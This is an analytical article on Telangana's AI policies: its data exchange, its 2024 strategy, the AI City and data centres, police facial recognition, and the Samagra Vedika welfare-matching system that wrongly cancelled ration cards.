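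The farm data exchange, ADeX, connects organisations that hold agricultural data with those that want to use it, such as app developers. It is open-source and uses common standards, according to IISc's *Agricultural Data Exchange (ADeX) launched in Hyderabad*. Its intended uses include market prices, pest alerts and credit for farmers. Without an exchange, the maker of a pest-warning app might have to negotiate separately with a weather office, a university and the agriculture department, and then convert three sets of files. ADeX is meant to remove most of that work. An exchange is less striking than a doubled income but probably easier to repeat in other fields, and the department tried to do so with TGDeX.

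### The Global AI Summit and the 2024 strategy

The state held its Global AI Summit in Hyderabad on 5 and 6 September 2024 and launched the strategy there. It also signed 26 memorandums of understanding with companies and institutions, including OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Such memorandums normally record an intention to work together and do not commit anyone to spend money.

In his foreword, Ranjan wrote that the strategy should make the state more efficient, cut costs and spread the benefits of AI to "every corner of our state". He put the most emphasis on "indigenous innovation", by which he meant local talent, regional datasets and language models suited to Telangana's culture. The focus on language models was a change from the 2020 framework, which had not included them.

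The department's technical argument for local models is shakier. It claimed that Western models typically translate a question into English, process it and translate the answer back, but large language models normally process Telugu text directly. They have usually been trained on much less Telugu than English, so there is still a case for collecting more Telugu data. They also often split Telugu words into more pieces than English words, which makes each answer slower and more expensive.

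The Hindu reported that Ranjan presented the strategy at the summit as a six-point agenda. It covered direction from an advisory council, AI in government, local data and models, training, support for start-ups and an AI City. It aimed to provide AI services to more than one crore people, over a quarter of the population, by the end of 2027.

That target may be easier to reach than it sounds. The department listed possible uses with the number of people each might serve, including 80 lakh for an improved version of the state's services app and 30 lakh for traffic management. Those two would be enough to meet it if they served different people. A driver who waits slightly less at a junction would count toward the target the same as a patient whose disease AI had caught early.

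Every department was also to appoint an AI officer, who would improve its data, prepare its staff and put AI into its services. The strategy included AI training for two lakh officials, aimed at raising their productivity by more than 20% by the end of 2025. The department promised to test productivity before and after the training, though it planned no such measurement for most of its targets. The deadline has passed, but neither the results nor a list of the officers appears to have been published.

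The department planned to test early versions of new AI products in government, run pilots and then put the successful ones out to tender. This was more cautious than Ranjan's promise to start-ups in New Delhi two months earlier of first orders without bids. The two could be consistent if the direct orders were only for pilots.

The department wanted 50 annotation centres, where 10,000 people would label data for AI developers. In 2020 it had expected automation to take over more than 30% of labelling tasks by 2024, so some of these jobs might not last. It also planned for five lakh students to earn Rs 5,000 a month for courses and labelling work in their holidays. If all of them took part for one month, the pay would come to Rs 250 crore. The IT department's total budget for 2026-27 is Rs 875 crore, up from Rs 774 crore the year before, according to Oneindia. The department expected private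 partners to share the cost but did not estimate it.

### The AI City and the data centres

Reddy unveiled the logo for the AI City, the most visible promise, on the first day of the summit, according to Lokmat Times' *AI City to come up on 200 acres near Hyderabad* (2024). The plan was for a 200-acre site with company offices, research centres, data centres and a "Centre for the Future" where the public could try out AI. Companies would get tax breaks for moving in, and each district would have a smaller centre linked online to the city.

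The AI City was still a plan in the 2025-26 budget, though the plan now included an AI university, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Budget 2025-26 to Be Presented in Assembly on Wednesday*. On 10 June 2025, after Ranjan's transfer, Sridhar Babu announced that the state would develop the AI City with private partners in Future City, a new urban area near Hyderabad, according to Telangana Today's *AI City to come up in Hyderabad under PPP mode* (2025).

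The state signed memorandums with two firms from the United Arab Emirates, Shaiva Group and Taranis Capital, and Sridhar Babu promised a foundation stone ceremony "in a few weeks", according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI City to Be Established Near Hyderabad Under Public-Private Partnership*. Almost 18 months later, no report of the ceremony seems to have appeared. The site can't be the whole reason for the delay, because other construction in Future City has moved quickly. In June 2026 Reddy said one new building there had gone up in less than six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bharat Future City Marks New Chapter in Telangana’s Growth* (2026).

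Data centres have made much more progress. Microsoft opened a group of them in Telangana in September 2026, according to The Siasat Daily's *Microsoft opens India South Central data centre in Telangana* (2026). Amazon began building one in Future City on 15 July 2026 as part of a Rs 60,000 crore investment that the state secured at Davos in 2025, according to The News Minute's *Foundation laid for new Amazon data centre in Telangana’s Future City*. Ranjan still headed the IT department when the state made that deal.

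Other projects are still being planned. In September 2026 the state signed an agreement with HyperVault, an affiliate of Tata Consultancy Services, for a Rs 70,000 crore AI data centre in Future City, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026). *Telangana plans India's first data centre city near Hyderabad* (Khan, 2026) reports that the state also plans a separate 1,500-acre "data centre city", more than seven times the size of the AI City.

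These investments are much larger than anything in the 2020 framework, but they are a different kind of project from the AI City that Ranjan's department described. The HyperVault centre would create 7,000 jobs, or one for every Rs 10 crore of investment. A start-up in Hyderabad rents its computing over the internet and gains little from having the servers nearby. The AI City was supposed to bring start-ups, researchers and the public together in one place, and there is no sign yet of such a place.

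In October 2026 Sridhar Babu told young developers that the government's job was "to give you the runway to take off" (Macharla, *Telangana building ecosystem to become global AI hub*, 2026). Ranjan has a similar view of the state's role. The minister also announced plans for a quantum computing centre. On 20 November he still described a global AI hub as something the state was committed to developing (Deccan Chronicle, *Telangana Pitches Hyderabad As Global AI Hub*, 2026).

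## Promises on responsible AI, facial recognition and automated welfare checks

### What the department promised in 2020

The 2020 AI framework included an ethics pillar alongside plans for data, skills and start-ups. In it, the Government of Telangana promised an AI Ethics Group led by academics, with members from government, companies and bodies such as NASSCOM and the World Economic Forum. The group would study problems such as bias and privacy and write guidelines for each sector.

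The pillar placed its firmest duties on companies. Any company using government-published data would have to report on how it had used the data ethically, and IT companies using it would have to put their employees through a data ethics course. The government was much vaguer about its own purchases. It would adopt guidelines for buying AI, which "may include encouraging the use of explainable AI", meaning systems whose reasoning a person can follow. It might also look for ways to let people contest a result.

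Training was the main exception. Government staff who used an AI system had to learn what it could and couldn't do, how to act on its output, and when a person must review a decision with legal effects. The ethics group was to decide the details.

None of these promises was law, and a policy document alone gives residents nothing to enforce. The department could have made the promises binding by writing them into orders, contracts or the terms of access to data. Because the reporting duty applied to companies, a department that used people's vehicle records to decide who got cheap rice would not have to report on its ethics to anyone, even though a start-up that used the state's bus timetables would have to report to the government.

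### The German partnership and the missing guidelines

The department did some work on the subject with GIZ, Germany's development agency. In 2021, Telangana joined a GIZ-backed network of AI policymakers from Africa and Asia. On 6 and 7 April 2022, the partners held a workshop in Hyderabad on how governments should buy AI, and Ranjan, then Principal Secretary, gave the keynote, according to the news outlet Sakshi.

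Officials from more than ten departments took part, including senior officers of the Hyderabad police. They discussed biased algorithms, unrepresentative data and privacy, with case studies from law enforcement, farming and health. On the second day they looked at their own purchasing procedures and at guidelines from Britain, the European Union and the World Economic Forum. So by the spring of 2022 the department and the police knew the usual safeguards. None of the case studies covered welfare, although the state already used software to check most of its welfare schemes.

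It is unclear whether the ethics group ever met or whether the workshop led to any guidelines, but the Government of Telangana's 2024 strategy suggests that little came of either. The strategy does not mention the group, leaves responsible AI to the planned advisory council, and again promises "clear guidelines and frameworks" for judging whether AI is fair. If the department had working guidelines from 2020, the strategy would probably have referred to them.

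Tamil Nadu went further on paper than Telangana, because its AI policy includes a scorecard for evaluating systems before release. The National e-Governance Division's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* reports that the policy also includes guidance on procurement, and dates it to a 2024 government order. But the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) dates the policy to 2020 and links the 2024 order to the state's separate AI Mission, which fits the other evidence better. Nobody is known to have used the scorecard, so its advantage over Telangana's unwritten guidelines is mostly theoretical. A check before release would also have come too late for Telangana's two riskiest kinds of system, which were already running when the department published its framework.

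### Police facial recognition in Hyderabad

In May 2021, during a lockdown, police stopped the social activist S. Q. Masood on his way home in Hyderabad and told him to take off his face mask. They photographed him with a tablet despite his objections and gave no reason. According to The Wire, they used an app called TSCOP, which can compare a face with the millions of images in a national police database. Masood wrote to the police to ask whether this was legal and what they would do with the picture. When he got no answer, he sued the state, the first such case in India, according to Reuters' *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court* (2022).

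In January 2022, the Telangana High Court directed the state to respond on police use of facial recognition (JURIST, *India court directs government to reply to policing and facial recognition technology*, 2022). Hyderabad's police commissioner, C. V. Anand, told the court that the technology was entirely legal. He said the police used it on people who were moving suspiciously or were suspected of an offence, and denied using it "covertly and non-consensually" (Jha, *Hyderabad Police justify facial recognition surveillance, top cop denies using it*, 2023).

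Masood said officers stopped and photographed him as he was riding home, and that he saw them do the same to several other people. The Wire argued that such photographs broke a 1920 law, under which the police could photograph people only after an arrest or conviction. A newer law lets the police collect more kinds of data from people they have arrested, but they had not arrested Masood.

The case was still open in March 2023, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can public trust endure in India amid high surveillance?*, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled since. The Supreme Court may issue a wider ruling. A. A. Rahim, a member of parliament, has asked it to review the Delhi police's use of facial recognition at protests in July 2026, according to Bar and Bench's *CPI(M) MP moves Supreme Court against use of facial recognition tech*.

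Campaigners object to the scale of facial recognition in Telangana as well as its legality. In Amnesty International's *India* (2021), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi said Hyderabad was "on the brink of becoming a total surveillance city". The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, found more facial recognition projects in Telangana than in any other state. In The News Minute's *Telangana has the largest number of facial recognition projects in India*, the foundation's lawyer Anushka Jain complained of a lack of accountability. Amnesty, the foundation and the rights group Article 19 mapped outdoor cameras in two Hyderabad neighbourhoods and estimated that the cameras covered 54% of one and 63% of the other.

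These figures don't show how many people the police have scanned. A project may be a small trial, and ordinary cameras can't identify people. But the state was also building a command centre, which it said would be able to process footage from 100,000 cameras in under a minute. The government argues that it needs the technology to prevent crime and find missing children. Masood told the magazine Slate, in an article that The Wire republished, that the police took photographs and fingerprints in poor and Muslim areas but not in rich ones. This is one activist's observation, but the police could easily answer it by publishing where they use the app.

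Mistakes are also likely when the police search a large database. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons, a search for one face among a million should produce about ten wrong matches. Whether these harm anyone depends on how carefully officers check them. Police in Telangana arrested Khadeer Khan because he looked like someone in camera footage, then ruled him out. Activists blamed surveillance technology, but it is not clear that software made the match, and an officer watching blurry video can make the same mistake.

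The police chose to use facial recognition and are responsible for it, so Ranjan's department was not the main actor, though it was not entirely separate. According to an undated Deccan Herald report, Anjani Kumar, then the city's police commissioner, said the police had transferred their "Integrated People Information Hub" to the IT department. The hub linked camera footage, fingerprints, call records and residents' profiles. Ranjan seems to have said little or nothing in public about police facial recognition.

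### Voters' photographs

The IT department had its own facial recognition system, which compared a person's face with a photograph on file. Residents could use it through a state app to renew a driving licence, and pensioners could use it to prove they were still alive, which they must do to keep their pensions. Such a check is less risky than a police search because it makes only one comparison, and it can save a frail pensioner a trip to a government office. The state also tested facial recognition on voters in the 2020 municipal elections.

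The researcher Srinivas Kodali cited government documents showing that the department had used photographs from voter identity cards for facial recognition, according to The News Minute's *Telangana govt under BRS used electoral roll photos for facial recognition*. He complained to the authorities in 2025, as BOOM reported in *Voter ID Data Was Used To Build Telangana’s Facial Recognition System*. According to The Reporters' Collective, a senior election official then confirmed in a letter that the state had used the voter data from March 2019 to July 2021 without the knowledge of the official's office. The state government confirmed that it had access to the data but did not say whether private firms had handled it.

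Ranjan headed the department throughout that period, and the system was the department's, though this does not prove that he approved the use of the photographs. Midway through the period, the department published a framework that called residents' privacy "of utmost importance".

### How Samagra Vedika matches records

Posidex Technologies built Samagra Vedika in 2016 to help the Hyderabad police profile people of interest, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera. The state tested the tool on food rations the same year and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018.

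The system links records from about 30 government databases without relying on a shared identity number. This is difficult because clerks spell the same name in many ways. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual technique, called entity resolution, as follows:

1. The software cleans the records and groups those that might belong together, so that it doesn't have to compare every record with every other.
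2. It compares pairs of records on details such as name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, and scores how likely they are to be the same person.
3. It treats pairs on one side of a chosen threshold as a match.
4. It collects the matching records into one profile.

For rations, the software then checks the profile against the rules. For example, a family with a four-wheeler can't have a ration card, so a link to someone else's car makes the family look ineligible.

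With a loose matching threshold, the software wrongly records poor people as owning other people's cars, while with a strict one it misses a car owner who spells his name differently on the ration form. Amnesty argued that a state that has paid for such a system to save money has a reason to accept loose matches. It noted that when the IT department presented Samagra Vedika to the World Bank, it covered the savings first and false accusations only much later. That order is suggestive, but it doesn't show where anyone set the threshold.

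Amnesty spent a year trying to find out more. It could not get the state's version of the software, so it planned to test Posidex's general product with invented records, but the price was too high. Posidex did not respond to Amnesty's findings. The IT department had earlier refused journalists' requests for the source code and data formats because the company had "rights over" them.

### Bismillah Bee's ration card

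Bismillah Bee, a widow of 67, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in Hyderabad with 12 relatives. The authorities cancelled her ration card in 2016. In 2021 they rejected her application for a new one because Samagra Vedika had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Her husband had cancer at the time and later died of it. With a card, the family could have bought rice at 1 rupee a kilo instead of about 40.

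A charity helped Bee trace the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials agreed that the software was wrong, then refused her again on the grounds that her family earned too much. The journalists found that this was also untrue. She was still waiting in January 2024.

Officials still had to verify applications in person, and they could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence. But they could accept its result without giving either, so refusing Bee took less work than approving her. She said nobody had come to see her home.

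Her case was one of several in a dispute over about 19 lakh (1.9 million) cancelled cards. The High Court had dismissed the petition because the lockdown was over. On 27 April 2022, three weeks after the procurement workshop, the Supreme Court of India (2022) criticised that dismissal as "cryptic" and ordered the state to check all the cancelled cards in the field. Chowdhury (2022) reported in *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* that the judges told the state it could not cancel a card before verifying it, and that the case was "not a luxury litigation".

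Nobody has shown how many of the 19 lakh cancellations came from false matches. The state was also acting on a 2016 national directive and applied 17 criteria, according to The News Minute. The best figures come from the court-ordered review, in which about 492,000 households applied. By July 2022, officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%.

The government had put the error rate for matching a house or vehicle to the wrong person at under 5%, and said it had corrected most of the mistakes. The Pulitzer Center's investigation treats the 7.5% as proof that the real rate was much higher, but the government's figure is a share of all matches, while the 7.5% is a share of refused families who asked for a review. Families with a good case were probably more likely to ask, and some may have become poorer since they lost their cards. On the other hand, the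 7.5% leaves out anyone who had died, moved or given up. If most of the 15,471 households had been eligible all along, some went without cheap food for up to six years.

The courts have not stopped the state from using the system. In November 2023 the High Court found another woman, Maher Bee, eligible for a card, but only when the state next issued new ones. Her family had also been left without a card because of a car it didn't own, and her husband cannot drive. Reddy's government then used Samagra Vedika to screen applications for new cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*. Telangana Today reported that the government also plans a single welfare card for each resident, with an "AI-based profiling system" to find duplicates.

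### Ranjan's defence

The department that issues ration cards made the final decisions, but the IT department promoted the system and spoke for it. In October 2018, three weeks after the Supreme Court restricted the use of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, Ranjan himself emailed his counterpart in the national government. He wrote that there was now "an immediate need" for ways to get a "360-degree view" without Aadhaar, and offered Telangana's system to the national government and other states. HuffPost India obtained the email under the right to information law and reported on it in *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020).

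The Court had restricted Aadhaar partly to protect privacy. In his email, Ranjan treated the ruling mainly as a technical problem that could be solved by a system that didn't need the Aadhaar number. Other states have since built similar systems, though it is unclear whether his offer influenced them. Rebelo (2025) reports in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* that Haryana's database marked living people as dead.

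In a speech in July 2019 he said that, given a person's name, he could produce their "entire digital footprint" with about 96% accuracy. Identity Week quotes what seems to be the same speech, crediting it only to the state's "IT Secretary". In it, the speaker also recommends the tool for "family tree analysis". If the 96% he boasted of means that 4% of profiles contain a mistake, about 1.2 million people would have a wrong profile in a state with 30 million profiles.

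An official demonstrated the system to HuffPost India's reporter by typing in the names of a famous sportsperson and the sportsperson's father. The search brought up 12 records, including exam details, a passport and four vehicles. It then showed a sibling whom the family had never declared in any government record. The official said that only very senior police officers could see such family networks.

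G. T. Venkateshwar Rao, the state's commissioner for electronic services, described the system much more modestly to HuffPost India. He said that there was "no profiling of persons in general", that the system linked records only when someone applied for a benefit or owed the state money, and that it kept a log of its users. He argued that the state needed no consent because it already held the data, and the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment allowed limits on privacy for aims such as preventing welfare fraud. Smitha Krishna Prasad, a privacy lawyer, replied that besides a legitimate aim, the Court required a law authorising the intrusion and required the intrusion to be proportionate.

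Prasad has the stronger argument. Someone who gives an address to the electricity board has not agreed to let the police look it up, and Rao named no law that permits it. His description is also hard to reconcile with Ranjan's speech. A system that can produce anyone's footprint from a name can profile people in general, even if officials mostly don't use it that way.

Ranjan gave his fullest defence of Samagra Vedika in January 2024, in reply to Al Jazeera. He said that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion, which was "opaque and misused and led to corruption", and that Samagra Vedika was "transparent and accountable". He called the critics' concerns "misgivings". He said that the state had bought the system by open tender, and that several departments had tested it on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy".

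The point about corruption is serious. A poor family may well do worse with an official who wants a bribe than with software that is usually right, and money lost to fraud doesn't reach the people who need it. But the department had refused to release the code, and Ranjan's reply gave no accuracy figures or sample sizes. Even a corrupt official can tell a family why it was refused. Masood, who brought the ration card case as well as his own, said local officials used to explain decisions but now "just don't know".

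### The data protection law

India passed its national data protection law in 2023, late in Ranjan's time at the IT department. The national government issued the law's rules only in November 2025, and under those rules most of the duties take effect in May 2027.

The law lets state bodies use personal data without fresh consent to provide a subsidy, benefit or licence if the person has previously agreed to such use or the data is in a government database that the national government has approved for the purpose. Samagra Vedika could probably qualify. Masood would gain little from the law because most of its duties don't apply when the police are preventing or investigating crime, and the national government can exempt a public body entirely for reasons such as public order.

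Bee would gain more, because anyone likely to use personal data to make a decision about a person must ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent, and the person can ask for corrections. The 2025 rules also limit the state to the data it needs for a benefit and require it to give people a contact for questions. But the law does not require a hearing before a department cancels a card, and the right to correct a record only helps people who know which record is wrong.

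### Whether the promises would have helped

The 2020 promises came after Bee's first cancellation but before her rejection in 2021. The compliance reports would not have helped her, because they covered companies using published data. Staff training might have helped a little, but officials could already overrule the software and had no reason to do so. A rule requiring a home visit before any card was refused would have been better, but the framework had no such rule.

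Explainable AI was the most useful idea in the pillar, and it would not have needed advanced technology. A rejection letter with the car's registration number and the owner's full name would have let Bee show the mistake in a day or two, without a charity's help. But explainability was only something the purchasing guidelines "may include". The state had also bought Samagra Vedika years earlier, so the guidelines would have helped her only if the department had applied them to existing systems too.

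The promises would have helped Masood less. More accurate or less biased software would not have made it lawful to photograph him. The police did not answer to the IT department, and they could have ignored an ethics group's advice to stop.
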